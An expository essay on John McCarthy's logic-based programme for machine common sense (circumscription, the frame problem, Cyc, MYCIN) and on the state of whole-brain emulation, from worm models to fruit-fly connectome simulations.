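McCarthy's favourite illustration came from an article about marking physics exams, in which a student is asked how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to read the barometer at the bottom and the top, then multiply the difference by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. The ratio is roughly 11,000, so a difference of 4 millimetres of mercury means a height of about 44 metres. But the student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall (three seconds gives about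 44 metres), compare its shadow with the building's, or lower it on a string and measure the string. He could also offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer, or ignore it, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

A program containing the formula relating air pressure to height could get the intended answer to the exam question about measuring a building's height with a barometer. A program that marked the exam would need to know about string, shadows and what janitors are likely to know, and nobody could list all the relevant facts beforehand. Even using the formula for falling bodies requires knowing that buildings have roofs from which a barometer can be dropped.

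People make an open situation bounded by assuming that only the things that seem relevant are relevant, and they can drop the assumption when something new turns up. In the barometer problem, for example, the examiner expects students to infer that the barometer is there to measure air pressure. McCarthy wanted programs to reason the same way rather than consider everything they know at once, but he admitted that formalizing relevance in a useful way would probably be difficult.

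### The Advice Taker

McCarthy's first design was the Advice Taker, which he proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958). People would improve the program by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

In his example, he is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The program has 17 premises. Some are particular facts, such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)). Others are general rules, for example that a person can walk between any two places inside somewhere walkable. The deduction runs roughly like this:

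1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If I do that, I will be at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so once I am at the car I can drive to the airport.
4. If I do that, I will be at the airport.
5. So walking to the car and then driving will ultimately get me to the airport.
6. I want to be at the airport, so: do(go(desk, car, walking)).

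The last line is an instruction, and the program would carry it out.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He doubted that the conclusion followed in any serious sense, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the premises didn't mention time. His main objection was that a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would need some way to pick out these 17. McCarthy had sketched an answer, in which the program files facts under the kinds of goal they help with, but he left the details for another paper. McCarthy replied that the example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved those they could easily make the model more complex. Researchers never solved all of them, so his prediction hasn't had a proper test, but solving some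 of them kept leading to new difficulties.

### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

The airport example had only a crude way of describing what actions do. McCarthy developed a better one in a 1964 Stanford report and in a 1969 paper with Patrick Hayes. The situation calculus is built on the formula

s′ = result(e, s)

where s′ is the situation that results when event e occurs in situation s. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. Nobody could ever describe one completely, so a program has only some facts about it, and people can always add more. McCarthy contrasted this with models in physics, where somebody decides at the start which planets to include and whether to treat them as points.

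Suppose a red block is on the table in situation s, and a robot moves it to the shelf. A programmer can write an axiom from which it follows that the block is on the shelf in result(move(block, shelf), s). The axiom doesn't settle whether the block is still red, because logic alone doesn't rule out that moving a block changes its colour. The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. With 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, there are 1,000 combinations, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't affect the property. According to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, the problem very soon blocked the early efforts to formalize common sense reasoning.

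A related problem, the qualification problem, is how to avoid listing everything that has to be true for an action to work. McCarthy pointed out that wearing clothes is a precondition for flying, but a travel agent doesn't mention it. A person can row a boat across a river unless the boat leaks, the oars are missing, or there is a fence down the middle of the river, which no programmer would have thought of. Another related problem, the ramification problem, is how to deal with an action's indirect effects. For example, if a robot carries a tray to the kitchen, the cups on it go too.

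People handle all this by assuming that things are normal until they have a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic doesn't allow that, because it is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from some sentences, it still follows when more sentences are added, since the old proof remains a proof. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You change your mind when you hear that the car is being repaired, and change it back when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. In the late 1970s several researchers found formal methods for this kind of nonmonotonic reasoning. McCarthy's method was circumscription, which he described in *Circumscription* as a formal version of jumping to the conclusion that the only objects with some property are those that can be shown to have it.

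### Birds, penguins and circumscription

Marvin Minsky, by then sceptical of logic, challenged its supporters in 1982 to express what everyone knows about whether birds can fly. McCarthy (1982) explained why this is hard with deduction alone. "All birds can fly" is false. A logician can make an exception for ostriches, but then has to add penguins, dead birds and birds with casts on their wings. There will also be exceptions that no one has heard of, which can hardly be part of everyone's common sense.

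McCarthy's answer used a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". Everything is abnormal in some way, so he made the predicate apply to particular aspects of a thing instead of to the thing as a whole. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, worked the example out with ostriches, and in his 2004 slides he used penguins. These are the axioms, each of which holds for every x:

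(1) ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x)

(2) bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))

(3) bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)

(4) penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x))

(5) penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x)

In words, things can't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1, as birds are. Birds can fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2, as penguins are. Penguins can't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3, so the rules allow for an unusual penguin that can fly.

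The axioms alone don't prove that an ordinary bird flies, because they allow it to be abnormal in aspect 2 for no reason. Circumscription adds the requirement that *ab* apply to as little as the axioms allow. In this example, the sets of birds and penguins are held fixed, while *flies* can vary to allow that minimum. The argument then has three steps.

1. Some abnormality is unavoidable. Axiom 2 makes every bird abnormal in aspect 1, and axiom 4 makes every penguin abnormal in aspect 2.
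2. No more is needed. Suppose nothing else is abnormal, and the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't penguins. Axioms 2 and 4 are true by construction. Axiom 1 is true because anything normal in aspect 1 isn't a bird, and so doesn't fly. Axiom 3 is true because a bird that is normal in aspect 2 isn't a penguin, and so flies. Axiom 5 is true because no penguin flies. The abnormalities from step 1 are therefore the minimum.
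3. With *ab* fixed, the axioms determine what flies. Anything that isn't a bird is normal in aspect 1, so by axiom 1 it can't fly. A bird that isn't a penguin is normal in aspect 2, so by axiom 3 it can. Every penguin is normal in aspect 3, so by axiom 5 it can't.

The result is

flies(x) ↔ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

or, the things that fly are the birds that are not penguins.

To apply this to Pip, a program needs to know that Pip is not a penguin, but people usually reach the conclusion without checking. McCarthy also considered letting *penguin* vary in the minimization, so that nothing counts as a penguin unless the facts require it. A program given only the fact that Pip is a bird then concludes that Pip flies. If someone then adds the sentence penguin(Pip), the program withdraws that conclusion, even though nobody has deleted or edited anything. Axiom 4 makes Pip abnormal in aspect 2, so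 axiom 3 no longer applies, and axiom 5 gives the opposite conclusion.

New kinds of exception are also easy to add. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) mentioned birds whose feet are encased in concrete. One extra sentence can make them abnormal in aspect 2, which stops the program from concluding that they fly, and another can add that they normally don't fly.

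The weakness of circumscription is that somebody still has to choose which predicates may vary. If *penguin* varies, the program concludes that there are no penguins in the world beyond those it has been told about. If *bird* varies too, and no particular birds have been mentioned, the program can eliminate abnormality completely by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy suggested keeping these choices in a separate database of policies, but he wasn't satisfied with the idea. He had also hoped that one simple scheme of abnormality would be enough for all common sense knowledge, but shortly before his deadline he found a small set of axioms about a canary called Tweety that left it undecided whether Tweety flies. No problem-solving program used circumscription yet. To check the ostrich proof, McCarthy had to guide an interactive theorem prover through it and supply the crucial definitions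 of *ab* and *flies* himself.

A more serious difficulty appeared when researchers applied the same idea to the frame problem. The obvious axiom is a "law of inertia", under which a fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards unless something is abnormal. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale tested this with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. In the intended outcome Fred dies, so the abnormality comes with the shot. But the axioms allow another outcome, in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each outcome has an abnormality that the other lacks, so neither set of abnormalities contains the other, and minimization can't rule out either outcome.

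McDermott, who had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, became discouraged about using logic in AI. McCarthy preferred to repair it. He liked a solution by Vladimir Lifschitz that minimizes causes instead of abnormalities. Since nothing in the axioms causes a gun to unload itself, it stays loaded and Fred dies. In his Kyoto lecture, McCarthy said it remained to be seen whether people could write a large body of common sense knowledge this way "without getting other unpleasant surprises". By 2004 he considered the frame, qualification and ramification problems "significantly solved" in the situation calculus, although its treatment of simultaneous and continuous events was still not entirely satisfactory.

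### Missionaries, cannibals and elaboration tolerance

The bird axioms are easy to extend because their author left room for exceptions. McCarthy wanted that property everywhere and called it elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact without being redesigned or starting again. He studied it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there will be eaten.

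AI textbooks usually represented the puzzle as Saul Amarel did, with three digits for the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. If two cannibals cross, the state becomes 310, and when one brings the boat back it becomes 321. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a student can easily write a program that finds the solution, which takes 11 crossings, but a person has already done most of the thinking by choosing this representation.

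In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) listed 20 changes to the story. In one, there is an oar on each bank, and rowing two people takes two oars. In others, there is a bridge, the boat leaks so someone has to bail while someone else rows, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him, or one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. People can understand any of these changes from a sentence or two and will agree on what the new problem is, but Amarel's digits cannot represent an oar.

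Logical sentences do better, though not nearly as well as English. One of McCarthy's axioms was that only a group of one or two can cross. To bring in Jesus, a programmer could edit this so that Jesus doesn't count toward the limit. McCarthy called such changes "education by brain surgery", because whoever makes them has to find the right formula and understand how it works. He also tried adding a sentence that any group that can cross can still cross with Jesus added. He thought this was a cheat because it doesn't mention walking on water, and it fits awkwardly with the limit of two. Even changing three missionaries to four is awkward, because the extra sentence that would be enough in English contradicts the old one in logic.

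Some changes to a problem are easy to state but hard to reason about. If the missionaries and cannibals all have different hats, which they can exchange, the solution stays the same, but a program may spend a very long time trying out exchanges. McCarthy himself sometimes got the consequences of a change wrong. He wrote that if the boat holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each can't. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can.

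McCarthy said he did not know how to write a situation calculus version that would tolerate even most of his list. He suggested that researchers using other methods might not have noticed the problem yet.

### Green's planner and STRIPS

Other researchers had tried to build working programs from these ideas long before 2003. In his 1969 thesis Cordell Green used a general theorem prover to make plans in the situation calculus. To get to the airport, such a program tries to prove that there is a situation in which I am at the airport. The proof has to produce one, such as

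result(drive to airport, result(walk to car, s₀))

where s₀ is the starting situation. Reading from the inside outwards gives the plan: walk to the car, then drive. It was an elegant method, but Green and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute found that the prover did far too much searching to be practical. McCarthy blamed the lack of any way to use heuristic facts to guide the search, and admitted that he'd had no proposal for one.

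STRIPS, the robot planner that Fikes and Nilsson built at the same institute, ran faster because it used less logic. It used theorem proving only for questions about a single situation. Ordinary program code worked out the next situation by looking up an action's preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. It avoided the frame problem by assuming that everything else stayed the same. As a result, STRIPS couldn't handle a sentence about more than one situation, such as one saying that the room is tidier than it was before the robot came in. In 1988 McCarthy said that all practical systems for reasoning about actions still used restricted languages of this sort.

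Logic programming involves a similar trade-off. The language Prolog accepts only certain forms of sentence and searches in a fixed order, so a programmer can predict what it will do. McCarthy gave it the facts that heating a container heats the bacteria in it, that hot bacteria die, and that a container is sterile if all its bacteria are dead. Prolog could verify that a heated can was sterile, but only by checking a list of its bacteria one by one. In full logic, a program can prove that heating kills all the bacteria in the can without needing a list. McCarthy thought logic programming was useful but unlikely to dominate AI. He wanted a database of general facts about the world that any program could use for any purpose, which he described in 1990 as still a goal.

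### MYCIN and its missing patients

The most impressive logical programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow subject. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and meningitis. It asked about symptoms and test results, applied rules of the form "if this pattern, then this action", and recommended antibiotics. It could also explain its reasoning. McCarthy wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983) that, when used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

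McCarthy noted that MYCIN could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It didn't really represent patients either. Doctors entered plenty of facts about the patient they were treating, but MYCIN had no way to refer to two patients and compare them, so it would have been hard to modify it to learn from its cases. It also didn't predict what a treatment would do. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. That would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before. When doctors entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response".

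Nobody put MYCIN into routine use. McCarthy asked experts why and got different answers. Some said it would be acceptable if someone kept its database up to date. Others said it was far from acceptable because it couldn't recognize cases beyond its limits. McCarthy wasn't sure it needed common sense, since the doctor could supply that, and surely would in the cholera case. MYCIN is good evidence that rules can capture a specialist's knowledge, and also evidence for McCarthy's view that such a program depends on a person to notice when a case is beyond its limits.

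### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to supply the missing common sense by hand. He started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The plan was for staff to write facts and rules in a logical language until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts they wrote. People eat only while awake. You can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely contain such facts, because readers would find them insulting. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, the program eventually began to generate questions from the facts it already had. The project became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994, and won its first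 substantial government contract in 1996.

*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years of work. Lenat died in 2023. Yuxi Liu, whose history of the project Tsai quotes in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years. Liu considers the project a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came.

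Cyc did have customers, including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, which used it for purposes such as detecting insider trading and streamlining databases, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Still, Liu is right by the test Lenat set. Lenat's estimate of the labour, 2,000 person-years, was quite good, but the team wrote about 120 times as many assertions as the rules he first thought necessary, and the program still didn't take over its own learning.

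Cyc is not a clean test of McCarthy's programme, because he and Lenat disagreed about what AI lacked. McCarthy thought the basic ideas were missing and that more entries in Cyc wouldn't supply them, so he worked on small puzzles. Lenat thought researchers already had enough ideas and lacked knowledge.

### The advice that nobody could write down

In the race paper, McCarthy listed problems that logical AI had not solved in representing common sense, context, action and a program's knowledge of itself. But he thought the largest qualitative gap between people and computers was in heuristics. This gap was hard to see because computers were millions of times faster than people. General theorem provers ran very slowly, and the fast programs had heuristics that worked for only one kind of problem.

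The Advice Taker was supposed to close this gap. In 1958 McCarthy promised that people would give it heuristics as sentences, in the same language as its facts. Someone might tell it not to bother with hats, and it would stop considering them. Nearly forty years later he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had managed to "get a start on the problem", though he mentioned that Josefina Sierra-Santibáñez was about to report some progress. He would have been content with a general program that took advice and ran at a twentieth of the speed of a specialized one. In his 2004 slides he mentioned one modest success, on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame. He and Tom Costello had come close to a program that searched no more than people do.

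This was a serious admission. Green's planner had failed in 1969 because it lacked such advice, and Bar-Hillel's question about the 17 premises was also largely about heuristics. Circumscription specifies which conclusions a program ought to reach but doesn't help it reach them in a reasonable time.

### Why did logical AI stall?

Critics have tended to blame logic itself. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" in capturing the world with logic much as Aristotle and Leibniz conceived it, and took its main lesson to be that people need frameworks that go beyond logic. McCarthy agreed that people don't seem to think in logic, but he argued that critics kept confusing logic with a particular choice of predicates. If one set of predicates can't express something, another might, and he invited the pessimists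 to prove a theorem showing that none could. The distinction is sound, but it makes his position very hard to refute, because he could blame any failure on the choice of predicates. Still, the failure to find a good set after several decades is some evidence against his position.

Lenat's own explanation was that the programs had too little knowledge. His earlier programs made promising discoveries but would "run out of steam" once they had exhausted their initial heuristics, according to a copy of Liu's essay on the site Neon Vagabond. Cyc's 30 million assertions are strong evidence against this explanation unless the necessary number is far higher, and nobody has given a good reason for any particular number. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus defends Cyc's aim more than its method. He writes that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", whatever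 becomes of Cyc.

Logicists, including McCarthy in 1983, have sometimes complained that too few people were working on the problem. In *Remarks on “Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense,” by John McCarthy* (2007), Thomason argued that formalizing whole areas of everyday reasoning is a job for a scientific community, and that philosophical logicians had mostly tested small changes to logic on a few artificial examples. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why most AI researchers chose to work on something else.

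Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus suspected that much of what people know can't be written down. McCarthy had a good reply to one version of this objection, that everyday concepts are too vague for logic. He pointed out that although nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay definitely climbed it in 1953, and McCarthy himself definitely never set foot on it. He conceded more about skills, accepting in a footnote to *Elaboration Tolerance* that even a mathematician or a stockbroker, who works entirely with symbols, "cannot verbalize his full set of skills".

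That footnote may explain the result of his audit. Lenat's staff could write down that people have to be awake to eat, because anyone can state this once it occurs to them. But a mathematician's sense of which approach looks promising comes from years of practice, and if she can't put it into words, nobody can tell it to an Advice Taker.

McCarthy wanted programs that learn from the beginning, although critics complained that logical programs didn't. His 1958 paper aimed for programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do. But he thought a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, so he worked on telling first. He was thinking of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by adjusting the weights it gave to various features of a position. Adjusting weights couldn't produce a new strategic idea if the program had no way to represent one.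 In his 2004 slides, McCarthy wrote that what a program can learn is limited by what it can represent. That is true, but the representation doesn't have to be one in which a person could write the lesson down. Today's language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, and nobody could have told it to them by setting their connection strengths by hand.

Of these explanations, the lack of learning and the knowledge that people can't state seem the strongest, and they support each other.

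### Where people use hand-written logic now

Hand-written logic is widely used in 2025 and 2026, mostly where people can fix the vocabulary in advance. Chip designers use automatic provers to check that a circuit meets its specification. Amazon's cloud business uses them to check whether a customer's access rules would let a stranger read private files. In August 2025 it also made generally available a service that checks a chatbot's answers against company policies written as logical rules. Planning researchers still describe actions by their preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did. Mathematicians write proofs in languages that a computer can check, and trained models now write many of these proofs.

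Medicine also uses logic for a more modest task than MYCIN's. The editors of SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for electronic health records, define many of its more than 350,000 concepts in a restricted logic. Software can then work out, for example, that bacterial pneumonia is an infection of the lung, but it doesn't recommend a treatment. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed combining a system like Cyc with large language models, which he thought would make the models more trustworthy and predictable.

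## What does simulating a brain require, and how far has it got?

McCarthy thought the biological route was hard because nobody could look closely enough at a working brain. Neuroscientists can now film about a million neurons at once in a living mouse, and they have mapped the entire nervous system of a fruit fly. But they still haven't built a model that does everything an animal's brain does, even for a worm with 302 neurons.

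### Recording, mapping and modelling

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of simulating a brain into three jobs: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that runs.

Electrodes can record individual spikes, but only from nearby cells, usually hundreds and at most a few thousand. Calcium imaging can record far more cells. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when they fire. They then film the neurons through a microscope. The largest such recording covers about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at two frames a second. A spike lasts only about a thousandth of a second, so the film shows roughly when a neuron was active but not when it fired each spike.

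No one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. Researchers have come closest with about 80 per cent in young zebrafish, which are transparent, and about half in worms. In people, they can record single neurons only during brain surgery or from implants. In one study of eight surgical patients, a single probe picked up at most about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and the recordings lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

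Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain, which technicians preserve chemically, cut into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph slice by slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one slice to the next. It sometimes merges two neurons or splits one in two, so people have to find and correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. The finished map is called a connectome.

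The modellers then write equations for every neuron, connect the neurons according to the map, and adjust the unmeasured values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can test the model against recordings they held back, or attach it to a simulated body and see how it behaves. Ideally the recordings and the map come from the same animal, but this is rare because researchers have to finish recording before they kill the animal to map its brain.

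### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A brain simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever internal means. A brain emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings, at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate her style very well, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, describes emulation as replicating "the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior".

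No one proposes to copy a brain atom by atom, so somebody has to decide how much detail is enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give minimum conditions in a later edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. To count as an emulation, a model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the synapses;
- distinguish between different types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a point neuron, which has a voltage but no shape;
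- run on the timescale of individual spikes.

They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 95 per cent of the neurons, up from 90 per cent in the earlier edition. They note that a model can meet this minimum and still predict the brain's activity badly.

The list doesn't require synapses to change with experience, so a human brain emulated to this standard might talk sensibly but be unable to remember the conversation the next day. That would fall short of what McCarthy demanded of human-level AI.

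### One neuron, step by step

Most models of whole brains use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It improves on the McCulloch–Pitts unit by adding time:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V_rest is the voltage the neuron settles at when it has no input. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls V back towards V_rest, more strongly the further V is from it. I is the current flowing in from other neurons, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much voltage a given current produces. The time constant τ determines how quickly V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets V, usually to V_rest.

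A computer works through the equation in small steps of length Δt:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest + R·I − V)

Take a neuron with a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −55, and a τ of 20 milliseconds. Give it a steady input with R·I = 16 millivolts, so that V heads for −70 + 16 = −54. With steps of 10 milliseconds, Δt/τ is one half, and V covers half the remaining distance each time:

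| Time (ms) | V (mV) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | input begins |
| 10 | −62 | |
| 20 | −58 | |
| 30 | −56 | |
| 40 | −55 | V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, and V returns to −70 |

If the input continues, the neuron fires every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second. If the input stops at 20 milliseconds, the voltage leaks away to −64 and then −67, and the neuron doesn't fire. A slightly weaker input, with R·I = 14, never makes it fire, because V only approaches −56. (These steps are too coarse for real work. The exact equation gives about 55 milliseconds between spikes, and simulations often use steps of a tenth of a millisecond.)

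In a network, the input comes from other neurons' spikes. The simplest rule for the effect of neuron j on neuron i is

effect = sign × N × W

where N is the number of synapses from j to i, which comes from the map. The sign is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the strength of one synapse. If W is 0.3 millivolts, a spike that arrives through 20 excitatory synapses pushes V up by about 6 millivolts.

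### What a wiring map leaves out

The map supplies little besides N. Two synapses that look alike under an electron microscope can differ in strength. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists other missing quantities, including the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, such as its threshold. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other experiments, or fit them to data. Different guesses can produce similar activity, so a good fit doesn't show that the guesses were right.

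Neurons also communicate without synapses. They release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift to other cells and change how they respond, sometimes for hours. The worm *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, testing 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently than the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also signal through neuropeptides. Electron microscopy also often misses gap junctions, where two neurons are in direct electrical contact.

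Finally, a connectome records the wiring at the moment of death, but not the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. This omission probably matters less in a fly than in a mammal. As Mineault explains, fly brains are very alike and their wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning. But even between two worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ.

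### The worm

John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The team traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. They combined sections from five animals, so their map does not describe any single worm.

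Forty years later there is still no complete model of the worm's nervous system, mainly because the other two jobs lagged behind. Worms bend and stretch, which makes it hard to track a neuron on film, and the best recordings from freely moving worms cover about 150 neurons in the head at fewer than two frames a second. Most of the worm's neurons probably pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing spikes, so the equation above doesn't suit them. How these neurons behave depends on their ion channels, the pores that let current through the membrane, and researchers have measured those in only a few cells.

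OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate everything in a worm from its ion channels to its crawling body. It had the 1986 wiring diagram but had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the muscles. Learning and the search for food or warmth remained future goals.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, closed that loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 kinds of ion channel. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical measurements and extended the results to the others by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model zigzags towards food in a simulated environment, as a real worm does. This is an impressive test of one behaviour,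 but the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and all of its neuropeptides.

Researchers can also try to predict a brain's activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each worm's neural activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds, and they estimate that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network is at best a simulation, and the data it needs grows quickly with the length of the prediction, even though it doesn't have to reproduce the brain's mechanisms.

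### The female fly's brain

FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the results. Another program used the synapses' appearance to predict most of the neurotransmitters, which largely determine whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

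Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the emulation report, and his colleagues turned the map into a running model the same year. They used about 127,400 of the neurons, with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation and the synapse rule given above. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. They fitted only one number, the strength W, which was the same for all 50 million synapses. To set W, they activated the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted it until a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

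They then tested the model on feeding and on cleaning the antennae, comparing its predictions with what happened when experimenters recorded, silenced or activated the same neurons in real flies. The model was right on 91 per cent of 164 predictions. It also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is strong evidence that wiring alone determines a good deal of what a fly does, since the model contained almost nothing else.

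The model isn't yet a whole fly brain in other respects. None of its neurons fire until the experimenter activates something, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, no learning and no body, and it treats dopamine, which has complicated effects on behaviour, as simple excitation. It includes about 91 per cent of the mapped neurons, which would meet the earlier edition's 90 per cent threshold for a whole brain but not the later edition's 95 per cent. It may also fall short on cell types, because its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit.

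Lappalainen and colleagues instead used training to fill in the missing numbers. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The training adjusted the neurons' time constants and the strengths of their synapses but left the wiring alone. Individual model neurons then responded to light, dark and direction much as the same neurons do in real flies, although the researchers had not trained the model on any recordings of neural activity. The success depended on assuming, correctly, that this part of the brain exists to detect motion. For most of the brain, nobody knows what task to train a model on.

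In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, presented a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body. FlyWire's map of the fly brain stops at the neck, but the circuits that coordinate the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A model built from that map therefore needs another program to turn the brain's commands into steps, and if the simulated fly walks well, that may be mostly because of the program.

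### The male fly and its legs

A map published in *Cell* in September 2026 filled this gap. HHMI Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord of a single male fly, about 166,700 neurons. Google worked on it with Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*.

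Within days, people were posting videos in which the fly's brain appeared to play Doom or the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. Mineault read the source code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator admitted it was overtrained on one piece of music and couldn't play others. Some projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own connections, so the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

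One hobbyist's account, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), is more useful because it explains how the system works. The system simulates all 166,700 neurons on a home computer, using Shiu's parameters. It takes visual input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the simulated fly's sense of balance. A graphics card computes 20 milliseconds of the fly's time in about 14 milliseconds, which is faster than real time, so computing power, at least, is no longer an obstacle to simulating a brain this size.

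Two studies have used nerve-cord maps to investigate walking. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated nerve cords and activated the neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The strongest leg rhythm came from a neuron that biologists already knew as a command to walk. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached a minimal circuit that still produced a rhythm, made up of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron.

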